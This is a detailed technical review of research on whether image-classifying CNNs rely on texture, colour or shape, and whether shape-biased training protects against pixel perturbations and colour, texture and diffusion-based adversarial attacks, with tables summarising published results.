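The Gram matrices used in style transfer don't separate colour from texture, because VGG-19's filters respond to colour too. If a filter for orange responds with 2, 3 and 1 at three positions in a photo of an orange cat, its diagonal entry in the matrix is 4 + 9 + 1 = 14. For grey elephant skin the entry would be close to zero, so an algorithm that matches the two matrices has to remove the orange. When a network classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, the wrinkles, the grey or both may be responsible. Converting the cue-conflict images to greyscale and recalculating the shape-bias score would be a simple check.

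Stylized-ImageNet has the same problem. AdaIN matches each filter's mean response to its mean response in a randomly chosen painting. This includes filters that respond to colours such as orange, so the photograph takes on the painting's palette as well as its brushwork. A network that benefits from training on these images may therefore have learned to ignore colour, texture or both.

### Accuracy without colour

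Burgert and colleagues included greyscale images in their suppression experiment with 16 broad categories. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept on these images and, for comparison, on images with the texture filter applied.

| | Greyscale | Texture filter |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9% | 98% |
| EfficientNet | 99% | 89% |
| CLIP ViT | 98% | 95% |
| ViT | 98% | 92% |
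| ConvNeXtV2 | 97% | 93% |
| DeiT | 97% | 93% |
| ConvNeXt | 96% | 91% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 96% | 90% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 95% | 87% |
| Swin | 94% | 91% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 92% | 80% |
| ConvMixer | 89% | 82% |
| MobileNetV3 | 86% | 76% |

Removing colour lowered every network's accuracy less than reducing texture did. In an older experiment with 16 categories, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), converting images to greyscale lowered accuracy by 4.8% on average for three networks and by 1.9% for people.

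The two columns of the table have a correlation of about 0.9 across the twelve networks. This is the best evidence here that sensitivity to colour and reliance on texture are connected. But the networks differ in size, design and training, and a better-trained network may simply be more robust to any mild change.

Colour matters more when there are 1,000 narrow classes to tell apart. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 on ImageNet, and its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4% in greyscale, which is 84% of its accuracy in colour. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) reports that an older CNN, VGG-M, kept only 67% of its accuracy in greyscale on a subset of ImageNet, and describes colour-selective filters at every depth of the network. Even so, Burgert and colleagues found that 78% of ImageNet classes depended more on texture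 than on colour.

The classes that depended unusually heavily on colour surprisingly include sunglass, tank suit, ladle, coffeepot and chain, few of which have a characteristic colour. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "tank suit" and "maillot", so almost any change to the image might change the network's prediction from one to the other. A loss of accuracy in greyscale therefore does not prove that the network had learned a typical colour for the class.

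How much networks depend on colour also varies with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found that performance fell substantially in greyscale on most of their medical datasets, where stains and skin tones help with diagnosis, and notably on satellite and aerial photographs. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted to other everyday photographs lost little. Shuffling the red, green and blue channels gave similar results overall, but a larger loss for images of skin lesions.

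### Colour, texture and shape in separate networks

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, trained separate ResNet-18 networks on shape, texture and colour to find out how much each cue could contribute. They cut the object out of its photograph and made three images from it. The shape image is a map of estimated depth within the object's outline. The texture image consists of four greyscale patches from inside the object. For the colour image, they split the picture into waves with a Fourier transform and randomly shifted the waves' positions, which destroys the layout. They tested the networks on three groups of 12 to 17 ImageNet classes, each chosen because one cue seemed especially useful for recognising the classes in it.

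| Classes chosen for | Shape only | Texture only | Colour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 90% | 84% | 71% |
| Texture | 64% | 81% | 65% |
| Colour | 70% | 73% | 82% |

Within each group, the network trained on the matching cue beat the other two, as expected from how Ge and colleagues chose the classes. More informatively, the colour network reached 65% or more on every group, when guessing would give 6% to 8%. But its images still contained some texture. Shifting the waves doesn't change their strengths, so the network could still tell fine grain from coarse grain and find the main direction of stripes. Ge and colleagues also tried plain colour histograms, which discard this information, and got worse results.

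These networks had to learn from one cue alone, so their accuracy indicates how much information the cue contains, not how much of it an ordinary network uses. When Burgert and colleagues removed both shape and texture from the images given to ordinary CNNs, leaving mainly colour, the networks lost almost all their accuracy. Colour alone is of little use to such a network, although it can still change a decision that also depends on other cues. Ritter and colleagues had earlier found that an ImageNet-trained CNN tends to match images by shape rather than colour, which is consistent with this secondary role.

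### Changing one sensitivity without the other

If sensitivity to colour were part of texture bias, training that reduces one should reduce the other. Kihara and colleagues trained the same ResNet-34 design in several ways and measured both, which allows a fairly direct test. Some versions were trained partly or wholly to match the class probabilities of a "teacher" network that had itself been trained without colour. One teacher was trained on edge drawings of the ImageNet photographs. Another was trained on recordings of a monitor displaying the photographs, made with an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness. The hue column gives the average accuracy over ten evenly spaced hues, including the original.

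| Training of ResNet-34 | Shape-bias score | Original images | Ten hues | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 73.9% | 61.8% | 84% |
| Labels and edge-drawing teacher | 0.27 | 71.1% | 66.1% | 93% |
| Labels and event-camera teacher | 0.38 | 69.7% | 65.4% | 94% |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 0.43 | 72.2% | 62.3% | 86% |
| Event-camera teacher only | 0.49 | 53.5% | 52.4% | 98% |
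| Adversarial training | 0.57 | 66.0% | 50.6% | 77% |

Adding stylized images doubled the shape-bias score but hardly improved accuracy on shifted hues. The edge-drawing teacher considerably improved robustness to hue but barely reduced the network's texture bias. The adversarially trained network had the highest shape-bias score and the worst robustness to hue. This comparison is less even, though, because Kihara and colleagues trained that network for fewer than half as many epochs as the others and without the random image changes the others received.

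Other experiments agree that robustness to colour doesn't require a large change in shape bias. In Hermann and colleagues' study, colour distortion during training raised ResNet-50's shape-bias score only slightly. Lengyel and colleagues used a similar method, colour jitter, which randomly alters the colours of training images, and tested ResNets on a range of hue shifts:

| Dataset | Ordinary training: original | Ordinary training: shifted | With jitter: original | With jitter: shifted |
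|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.7% | 54.7% | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| Flower species | 66.8% | 13.4% | 68.8% | 68.4% |
| Car models | 76.5% | 55.6% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

Colour jitter removed most of the loss on ImageNet and nearly all of it on flowers and cars. If jitter changed the shape-bias score as little as it did in Hermann and colleagues' experiment, these networks were still strongly biased towards texture.

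Training on stylized images did surprisingly little for robustness to hue, given their random palettes. Kihara and colleagues' network was trained on ordinary photographs half of the time, and in those colour still helped to predict the class. It could have learned to use colour in images that look like photographs and ignore it in images that look like paintings. Jitter prevents this by changing the colours of otherwise ordinary photographs. On this evidence, stylized training is a poor form of colour augmentation, at least when ordinary images are mixed in.

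### Negative images

A photographic negative replaces each colour value X, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 − X, so an orange tiger turns blue and its dark stripes turn nearly white. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) used negatives as images with the same shapes but different colours. That description leaves out that a negative also swaps light and dark, which a hue shift mostly does not. The edges and surface pattern stay in place, but their contrast is reversed.

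People cope well with negative images. *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (2017) reports an experiment in which ten participants viewed photographs of traffic signs, and their accuracy was only 1% to 1.5% lower on negatives. Hosseini and colleagues also trained a small CNN on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy was 79.7% on regular images and 38.7% on negatives. When they added negatives to the training images, its accuracy was about 78% on both.

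They then deliberately mislabelled the negatives, so that a negative car, for example, counted as a bird. The network learned this too, classifying 75.4% of new regular images correctly and giving 75.7% of new negatives their altered labels. To do so, it had to use both the shape and whether the image was a negative. A CNN of the same design can thus learn either to ignore whether an image is a negative or to change its classification because of it, depending on the training labels.

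Hosseini and colleagues also trained the network on regular images of all ten classes but negatives of only nine. It classified 75.8% of the tenth class's negatives correctly, so a network can recognise objects in strange colours without having seen every kind of object that way. This depended on batch normalization, which rescales the responses within a network during training. Without it, accuracy on the tenth class's negatives was 15.6%, lower than the 21.4% for a network trained on no negatives. The network without batch normalization probably learned to treat being a negative as evidence against the tenth class, because all the negatives in its training came from the other nine.

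### Class cue or unfamiliar colours?

Recolouring could plausibly fool a network in two ways. On the class-cue account, the network has learned to associate certain colours with certain classes, so the new colour is evidence for a wrong class. On the unfamiliarity account, such colours were absent from the network's training data, so its filters respond to them unpredictably.

The toy model can express the class-cue account with a third term:

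M = w_T · T + w_S · S + w_C · C,

where C is how strongly the colour favours the correct class and the three weights add up to 1. Let the colour weight be 0.2 and all three cues equal 1. Greyscale sets C to 0 and lowers the margin from 1 to 0.8. A colour typical of another class sets C to −1 and lowers it to 0.6. Wrong colours should therefore do more harm than missing ones. Training on random colours should help, because it makes colour useless as a clue, but it should also cost some accuracy wherever colour was informative.

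Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, compared the effects of missing and wrong colours on six datasets. They made the wrong colours by switching the three colour channels in a fixed order, which shifts hues by a third of the colour wheel. Networks trained without colour augmentation always did best on the original images, worse in greyscale and worst with switched channels. People also use colour as a class cue, but a wrong colour mainly slows them down. In psychological studies that Singh and colleagues cite, people named natural objects such as fruit fastest in their usual colours, slower in greyscale and slowest in wrong colours, though colour made little difference for man-made objects.

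The unfamiliarity account predicts the same order, so the order doesn't settle the matter. Singh and colleagues measured how far each change moves the distribution of pixel values from the original, and greyscale moved it less than switching channels did. But unfamiliarity alone can't explain the size of the losses. Greyscale moved the distribution by 0.06 on both STL-10, which has ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. Yet networks trained from scratch kept 91% of their accuracy in greyscale on STL-10 and only 47% on Tiny ImageNet. (The table of results labels both datasets "STL-10".) The finer distinctions in Tiny ImageNet may require colour, although any change is also more likely to cause errors when a network has to choose among 200 classes.

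The class-cue account has more difficulty explaining the results for car models in Lengyel and colleagues' table. Manufacturers sell the same model in many colours, so colour should be of little use in identifying it, yet hue shifts reduced accuracy from 76.5% to 55.6%. Either the network could not handle unfamiliar colours, or it had learned accidental associations, for instance because most of the training photographs of one model showed red cars. Jitter raised accuracy even on the original images, which suggests that accidental associations were at least part of the problem. Jitter didn't reduce accuracy on the original flower images either, although colour clearly helps to identify flowers. The benefit of more varied training images may have outweighed the loss of colour information.

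The strongest evidence against the unfamiliarity account is Kihara and colleagues' network that learned only from the event-camera teacher. Its training photographs all had their original colours, so it had no more experience of strange hues than an ordinary network, yet it kept 98% of its accuracy when the hue changed. Its teacher's answers depended only on patterns of brightness, so colour was of little use in learning to match them. The network's low accuracy on the original images may partly explain the high figure, since the images it did classify correctly were probably easy. The networks that combined labels with a colour-blind teacher are safer evidence, because two of them had higher absolute accuracy on shifted hues than the ordinary network. A third network, whose teacher had learned from differences between slightly shifted greyscale copies of a photograph, reached only 58.4%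 over the ten hues, against 61.8% for ordinary training.

Colour-augmented networks, however, show that unfamiliarity also matters. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-trained ResNet-18s on photographs of birds and flowers in three ways. In the third, they trained the networks with jitter and random channel switching first, then on the original colours.

| Dataset and training | Original | Greyscale | Switched channels |
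|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, no colour changes | 77.4% | 31.0% | 17.6% |
| Birds, jitter | 75.1% | 38.9% | 34.1% |
| Birds, jitter and switching | 71.5% | 45.4% | 69.9% |
| Flowers, no colour changes | 97.4% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Flowers, jitter | 97.5% | 78.8% | 76.4% |
| Flowers, jitter and switching | 97.2% | 85.4% | 96.2% |

Training with switched channels lowered the bird network's score on the original images by about six points, as the class-cue account predicts for a task in which colour is informative. The network scored 69.9% on images with switched channels, which it had seen in training, but only 45.4% in greyscale. If it had simply stopped using colour, the two scores should have been about the same. The gap would be explained if greyscale was unfamiliar to the network, or if the network ignores which colours are present but still uses the contrast between them, for example to separate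 a red breast from an equally bright green background. Training and testing on images with reduced colour contrast could help to distinguish these explanations.

Both mechanisms probably contribute, and the class-cue account explains more of the results as long as it includes accidental associations. Neither requires a network to rely on surface pattern, so the success of a plain hue shift is evidence about how networks use colour. The explanation's third claim, which groups colour and texture attacks, therefore needs a separate argument for each.

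## Does training on stylized images protect against small perturbations?

Training on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) gives a network little or no protection against small perturbations. A ResNet-50 trained only on stylized images does about as badly as an ordinary one, or slightly worse, against attacks computed on the network itself. Adding ordinary photographs to the training helps slightly at best, and far less than adversarial training does.

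These tests use Lp-bounded perturbations, which are not semantic attacks because they change each pixel value only slightly and leave the object's visible colours and surface as they were. The tests still matter for the texture explanation because a change of 10 levels out of 255 can lay a faint pattern over the whole picture but is too small to erase the outline of a dark car against a bright sky. If networks fail because they rely on fine surface patterns, a network that has learned to use outlines should be harder to fool in this way. The texture attack tAdv also works mainly through small pixel changes, so a defence that fails these tests is unlikely to stop it.

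### One perturbation for every image

Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, tested the ResNet-50s of Geirhos and colleagues with universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes that the attacker adds to every image. To find one, the attacker looks for the pattern δ that does the most damage over a whole set of images:

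maximise Σ_i L(x_i + δ, y_i) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10,

where L is the loss on image x_i with label y_i. The search goes through the images in batches, adjusts the pattern to raise the total loss on each batch, and cuts back any pixel change that exceeds the limit. Because the same pattern has to work on cats, cars and fish, it can't exploit the details of one photograph. This makes it weaker than an attack tailored to each image, but it reveals more about what the network responds to in general.

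The table shows the share of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images that each network misclassified. Each column is a network under test, and each row is the network Co and colleagues used to compute the perturbation.

| Perturbation computed on | ImageNet network | SIN + ImageNet network | SIN network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 23.9% | 25.4% | 39.8% |
| ImageNet network | 92.5% | 63.3% | 48.3% |
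| SIN + ImageNet network | 86.9% | 91.7% | 70.0% |
| SIN network | 56.5% | 69.9% | 92.4% |
| VGG-19 | 50.1% | 38.7% | 44.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 66.0% | 51.1% | 49.9% |

In the white-box tests, the ImageNet network reached an error of 92.5% and the SIN network 92.4%. The SIN network had fewer correct answers before the attack, so it kept a larger share of them, 13% compared with 10% for the ImageNet network. These differences are very small, but both errors are close to the maximum, so a perturbation limit of 10 may be too large to reveal a modest advantage.

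The transfer results look much better for the SIN network. The ImageNet network's pattern raised the SIN network's error from 39.8% on untouched photographs to 48.3%, an increase of 8.5 percentage points. The same pattern gave the ImageNet network an error of 92.5%. The patterns from VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, both trained on ordinary photographs, added 5 and 10 points to the SIN network's error. Testing the SIN network only with patterns from networks trained on ordinary photographs would therefore make it seem nearly immune.

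Co and colleagues conclude that stylized training doesn't reduce the vulnerability but shifts it to a different set of features. The SIN network's high white-box error and low transfer error support this. The shift is asymmetric, however, in that the ImageNet network is sensitive to much of what disturbs the SIN network but not vice versa. The SIN network's pattern raised the ImageNet network's error from 23.9% to 56.5%, an increase of nearly 33 points. VGG-19's pattern raised it by 26 points, even though VGG-19 was trained on the same images as the ImageNet network. Stylized training seems to have removed some weaknesses and left others that are just as useful to an attacker who can find them.

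Targeted attacks gave similar results. Co and colleagues computed a separate universal pattern for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and counted how many images the network assigned to that class when the pattern was added. Most patterns succeeded on 50% to 70% of images for the ImageNet, SIN and mixed networks, with slightly lower rates for the mixed network. The "police van" pattern worked on 55% of images for the ImageNet network and 68% for the SIN network, and the two networks' patterns looked different.

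Shape-ResNet, the mixed network after fine-tuning on ImageNet, responded almost exactly like the ImageNet network. The ImageNet network's pattern gave Shape-ResNet an error of 81.9%. Fine-tuning had evidently undone most of the change in what the network was sensitive to, which is consistent with Shape-ResNet's low shape-bias score.

Combining the networks should help if they have different weaknesses. Co and colleagues averaged the class probabilities of the ImageNet, SIN and mixed networks. The combination kept 20.4% accuracy against the most damaging of their patterns, compared with about 8% for each network alone. Its accuracy on clean images was 76.0%, almost the same as the ImageNet network's. But they had computed the patterns on single networks, so the attacks on the combination were partly transfer attacks. An attacker who knew about the combination could search for one pattern that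 raises the loss of all three networks. The mixed network's pattern also greatly reduces the accuracy of the other two, which suggests that such patterns exist.

### Perturbations tailored to each image

An attacker who can choose a new perturbation for every image doesn't need nearly as large a limit. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε).

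Here ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, α is the step size and ε is the limit on how far each pixel value can move from its original value. At each step, every pixel value moves in the direction that raises the loss, and clipping brings it back to the limit if it has moved further than ε.

Gavrikov and Keuper used this attack on their 48 ResNet-50s, with 40 steps and a limit of 0.5 out of 255. They chose this tiny limit because networks without adversarial training are so easy to fool. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so it couldn't record a change of half a level, but the network receives decimal numbers and responds to the change.

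| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean images | Under attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 18.4% | 24% |
| SIN only | 60.2% | 12.3% | 20% |
| SIN + ImageNet | 74.6% | 22.5% | 30% |
| SIN + ImageNet, then fine-tuning (Shape-ResNet) | 76.7% | 21.2% | 28% |
| Torchvision recipe V2 | 80.3% | 39.9% | 50% |
| NoisyMix | 77.1% | 50.7% | 66% |
| Adversarial training, limit 1 | 72.0% | 66.4% | 92% |
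| Adversarial training, limit 8 | 54.5% | 52.6% | 96% |

The SIN network had the lowest accuracy under attack of all 48 networks, although it had the highest shape-bias score, 0.81. This was partly because its accuracy on clean images was low, but it also kept a slightly smaller share of its correct answers under attack than the original network did. Mixed training helped by about four points. Seven of the 15 networks in the adversarial training group stayed above 60%.

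True worst-case accuracy may be lower for all of these networks, because the search used a step size of 2 out of 255, four times the limit. Almost every step therefore carried a pixel value across the whole permitted range, and the search mostly tried combinations of +0.5 and −0.5. This may matter little, since the loss is almost linear over so short a distance and the most damaging values lie at the extremes. A search with smaller steps would show whether the step size matters.

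Two other comparisons agree that stylized images alone don't help. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, ran a three-step version of PGD against ResNet-50s with each kind of training:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy at limit 3/32 | Accuracy at limit 3/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.1% | 34.7% |
| SIN | 39.6% | 25.5% |
| ImageNet + SIN | 53.9% | 38.5% |

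The table doesn't name the norm, but these accuracies would be implausibly high for an L∞ limit of 3/32, which is 24 levels out of 255. An L2 limit is more likely. An L2 norm of 3/16, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, is about an eighth of a level per value. Mixed training improved robustness by two to four points, which Utrera and colleagues emphasise. They don't discuss the SIN network, which was 9 to 13 points worse than the ordinary one. Most of that gap corresponds to its lower accuracy on clean images. If these networks had the same clean accuracies as those in the previous table, the SIN network kept 42% of its correct answers at the larger limit, compared with 46% for the ImageNet network and 52% for the mixed network.

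Kihara and colleagues found even less benefit from mixed training. They plotted the accuracy of their ResNet-34s under PGD attack for perturbation limits from 0 to 1/255 and measured the area under the curve. The area was 6.2 for ordinary training, 6.5 for training on ImageNet and SIN together, and 24.1 for adversarial training. Adding the stylized images doubled the shape-bias score but barely changed robustness to these perturbations. Training with random noise raised the score only from 0.21 to 0.26, but it raised the area to 11.5.

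### Shape bias and robustness across many networks

Gavrikov and Keuper's collection also allows a broader test of whether networks with more shape bias are more robust to small perturbations. Across all 48 networks, the values in their tables give a rank correlation of about 0.5 between shape-bias score and accuracy under attack. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the networks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) Without the 15 networks in the adversarial training group, the correlation drops to about 0.1, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 33 networks. The apparent connection thus comes almost entirely from adversarial training, which produces both high robustness and fairly high shape-bias scores.

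The exceptions among the other networks are large. Torchvision's recipe V2 has a score of 0.17, yet its accuracy under attack is more than three times that of the SIN network. NoisyMix, which mixes training images and adds noise to them, has a score of 0.32 and an accuracy under attack of 50.7%. A combination of two other augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, has a higher score, 0.52, but an accuracy of 40.4%.

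Within the adversarial training group, Gavrikov and Keuper describe an inverted U, in which accuracy under attack rises with shape bias up to a score of around 0.5 and then declines. They therefore suggest that a balance of shape and texture works best. A simpler explanation for the decline is that networks trained against larger perturbations have higher shape-bias scores but are less accurate on clean images, which limits their accuracy under attack. The network trained with a perturbation limit of 8 scored 0.72 and classified only 54.5% of clean images correctly, but it kept 96% of those correct answers under attack. In this group, the share of correct answers kept rises almost steadily with the shape-bias score, with a rank correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.44 for plain accuracy under attack.

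A correlation of 0.98 doesn't show that these networks are robust because they use shape. Both measures rise with the size of the perturbations used in training, so one need not cause the other. The cue-conflict score also may not reflect shape use in these networks. Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training raised this score more than training methods designed to promote shape use did, but caused no significant shift towards shape on their own benchmark, REFINED-BIAS.

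At least one strongly shape-biased network resists small perturbations without adversarial training. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained ResNet-50s on images that were at first blurred, low in contrast and almost colourless, like a newborn's vision, and gradually became normal. One version had a shape-bias score above 0.8, compared with 0.34 for ordinary training on the same photographs. At the strongest setting of a PGD attack, accuracy was 39% with this method and 11% with ordinary training.

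Lu and colleagues' result could still fit the texture explanation if stylized training fails because it doesn't teach networks to use overall shape. Lu and colleagues tested this with pictures in which the elements of a natural scene together form a hidden shape. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images identified the shape in 14% of the pictures, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 36% for the most shape-biased of their own networks. A network may therefore score high on cue-conflict images only because it has learned to ignore certain surface patterns. But their training also removed faint detail from the early images, so the network may have learned to ignore faint changes regardless of what it learned about shape.

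### Attacks computed on an edge detector

An attack can target contours more directly by computing a perturbation on a network that detects edges. Cosgrove and Yuille (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, used HED, a CNN that gives each pixel a probability of lying on an edge. They used ten steps to compute small perturbations, limited to 16 out of 255, that changed HED's output, and then gave the altered photographs to ImageNet classifiers. The suppression attack lowered the edge probabilities everywhere, the activation attack raised them everywhere, and the untargeted attack made the edge map as wrong as possible.

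| Attack on HED | ImageNet network | ImageNet + SIN network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 74.1% |
| Untargeted | 46.2% | 41.0% |
| Suppression | 45.5% | 51.8% |
| Activation | 35.0% | 48.8% |

The arrangement of the pixel changes mattered as well as their size. When Cosgrove and Yuille randomly shuffled the pixels of one activation perturbation, the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy recovered from 37.2% to 71.4%.

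Training on stylized images as well as photographs made the network 6 points better against the suppression attack and 14 points better against the activation attack, but 5 points worse against the untargeted attack. Cosgrove and Yuille infer that the untargeted attack disrupts shape more, while the other two disrupt texture more. This would explain the pattern, but the argument is circular, because the only evidence for what each attack disrupts is which network it harms. One could check the explanation independently by measuring how each perturbation changes the contours and surface patterns in the images, or by testing whether people see the difference when the perturbation is enlarged.

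These are also transfer attacks, computed on HED, which was built from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. In Co and colleagues' experiment, a universal pattern from the similar VGG-19 added 26 points of error to the ImageNet network but only 13 to the mixed one. Some of the mixed network's advantage against suppression and activation may therefore come from being less similar to HED. That can't explain why it did worse against the untargeted attack, so the attacks probably do differ in what they disturb. None of these results shows how well either classifier would withstand an edge attack computed on that classifier itself.

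### How one-step attacks can flatter a network

The best result for training with stylized images came from a weaker kind of test. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, combined pairs of ImageNet photographs by style transfer, for example a chimpanzee's shape with a lemon's texture. Stylized-ImageNet would label such an image by its shape alone. Li and colleagues gave it a mixed label,

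label = γ · (shape class) + (1 − γ) · (texture class),

with γ = 0.8, so the network had to assign 80% of the probability to "chimpanzee" and 20% to "lemon". They trained on these images together with the original photographs, and the method slightly improved accuracy on clean images, from 76.4% to 76.9% for ResNet-50.

To test robustness, they used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full permitted size:

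x' = x + ε · sign(∇L).

Under attacks limited to 16 out of 255, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified 17.1% of images correctly, the network with mixed labels 27.4%, and the SIN network 5.6%. For the larger ResNet-152, mixed labels raised accuracy from 25.2% to 39.6%. But a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix and MoEx, two methods that mix pairs of training images without style transfer, reached 41.0%. This network was less accurate than the ordinary one on stylized images (5.0% against 7.4%), so its robustness is unlikely to come from better use of shape.

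FGSM measures the slope of the loss only once, at the original image. If the loss curves, the direction that looks worst at the start may lead somewhere harmless. Suppose the margin in favour of the correct class depends on the change δ to a single pixel as

M = (δ − 2)² − 1,

with a limit of 8 in either direction. At δ = 0 the margin is 3, and increasing δ lowers it. FGSM therefore moves all the way to δ = 8, where the margin is 35 and the answer is safer than before. An attack that moves one level at a time reaches a margin of 0 at δ = 1 and −1 at δ = 2, where the network gives the wrong answer. The network was vulnerable all along, but the large step passed over the weak point. Training can also leave the slope near ordinary images small or misleading without removing the errors a little farther away, and this makes a network look robust to FGSM in particular.

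An attack with 40 steps did about as much damage to the ordinary ResNet-50 as a one-step attack with a perturbation limit 32 times larger. One step with a limit of 16 reduced its accuracy to 17.1% in Li and colleagues' test, and 40 steps with a limit of 0.5 reduced it to 18.4% in Gavrikov and Keuper's.

One-step attacks can also change which training method seems better. Kihara and colleagues trained two ResNet-34s with a stronger modern recipe, one of them with an additional teacher network that had learned from event-camera recordings. Averaged over three perturbation limits up to 1/255, accuracy under FGSM was 34.7% without the teacher and 28.7% with it, but under ten-step PGD the two were nearly tied at 16.7% and 16.3%. A one-step attack can also understate an improvement. DeepAugment with AugMix improved ResNet-50's accuracy by less than two points in Li and colleagues' FGSM test, but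 by 22 points under Gavrikov and Keuper's 40-step attack. These two tests used very different perturbation limits, so the number of steps may not be the only reason for the gap.

The benefit of mixed labels holds under a stronger attack, at least at a very small limit of half a level. Gavrikov and Keuper included Li and colleagues' networks among their 48, and the one with mixed labels reached 26.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 18.4% for the original. They also tested two networks that Li and colleagues had trained on the same kind of combined images, one with only shape labels and one with only texture labels. These reached 25.2% and 16.8%, respectively. Because the two differed only in their labels, this comparison is the cleanest evidence here that learning to classify by shape gives some protection. The difference is about eight points, and the network with shape labels still lost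 two thirds of its correct answers.

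## Do shape-biased CNNs withstand colour and texture attacks?

Nobody has yet shown that shape-biased CNNs withstand colour and texture attacks. Several attack papers use Shape-ResNet as a shape-biased target. It is about as easy to fool as an ordinary ResNet-50, but it is also about as biased towards texture. Another CNN, trained to use both shape and texture, clearly resists colour attacks better when the attacker computes them on a different network. That may be because it relies less on texture, or only because its weaknesses differ from those of the attacker's network. No published experiment appears to have computed the same colour and texture attacks directly on CNNs with different amounts of shape bias.

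### How the newer attacks change a photograph

The colour attacks that followed the plain hue shift differ mainly in how they keep the picture natural. ReColorAdv, from *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), applies the same colour mapping to every pixel, so all pixels of one grey might become the same slightly bluer grey. The changes are small, as measured in a colour space that roughly matches human perception. Using red, green and blue values instead produced bright green blotches. ACE, a similar attack, adjusts each colour channel with a simple curve.

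*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) allows larger changes but treats parts of the picture differently. The attack leaves lightness alone and adds random amounts to two colour channels, one running from green to red and the other from blue to yellow (*Back in Black*, 2021). In regions where people would notice odd colours, such as sky or skin, it keeps these amounts within a natural range. It repeatedly tries random colours to find ones that fool the classifier.

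*Natural Color Fool* takes its colours from other photographs. A segmentation network labels the regions of the image, for instance as car or mountain. The attack then picks one of 20 realistic colour distributions for each kind of region and shifts the image's colours toward those distributions. It tries 50 combinations, keeps the most damaging one and refines it with gradient steps. It repeats this process ten times and uses the best result.

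Newer attacks use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, ran Stable Diffusion backward to find the noise from which it would recreate a photograph. Their attack, ACA, then alters this noise so that the recreated picture fools a classifier, which can change the picture's colour, texture and shape at once. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, first fine-tuned the diffusion model on the photograph being attacked to preserve more of its structure. They compared their attack, APA, with DiffPGD-MI, which they class as a texture attack. DiffPGD-MI adds a small pixel perturbation and then passes the image through a diffusion model.

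### Attacks transferred to two shape-trained networks

Both diffusion studies tested Shape-ResNet and a "debiased" ResNet-50 on 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set. Li and colleagues trained the debiased network on style-transfer images with mixed shape and texture labels. The attacker computed every transferred attack on ViT-B, a vision transformer. The table shows the share of images that each network misclassified, including those it got wrong without an attack. For comparison, the first column gives the results of attacks computed on the standard ResNet-50 itself.

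| Attack | Standard, attacked directly | Standard, transferred | Shape-ResNet, transferred | Debiased, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 88.0% | 49.7% | 49.6% | 35.1% |
| ReColorAdv | 96.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 11.6% |
| ACE | 99.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 11.6% |
| ColorFool | 90.1% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 20.3% |
| Natural Color Fool | 91.4% | 50.6% | 47.5% | 34.4% |
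| cAdv | 97.2% | 26.1% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| tAdv | 99.0% | 25.8% | 25.4% | 16.4% |
| DiffPGD-MI | 96.8% | 44.2% | 45.5% | 40.0% |
| ACA | 88.3% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 55.6% |
| APA | 99.7% | 75.4% | 75.5% | 72.4% |

Shape-ResNet's error stays within about three points of the standard network's, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 images. Chen and colleagues conclude that shape-texture debiased models "can still be easily broken". Shape-ResNet's result is weak evidence about shape bias, however, because the network was fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet photographs at the end of training and has a shape-bias score of 0.23, against 0.22 for a standard ResNet-50. Under the texture explanation, two networks with the same preference for texture should be about equally vulnerable, so this result neither supports nor contradicts it.

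The debiased network did better against every attack. Part of the difference comes from its lower error on clean images, so it is fairer to compare the errors each attack added. ColorFool added 29 points to the standard network's error and 16 to the debiased network's. Across the colour attacks and tAdv, the debiased network gained 27% to 50% fewer errors than the standard one. This is the best evidence so far that training on conflicting shapes and textures helps against semantic attacks.

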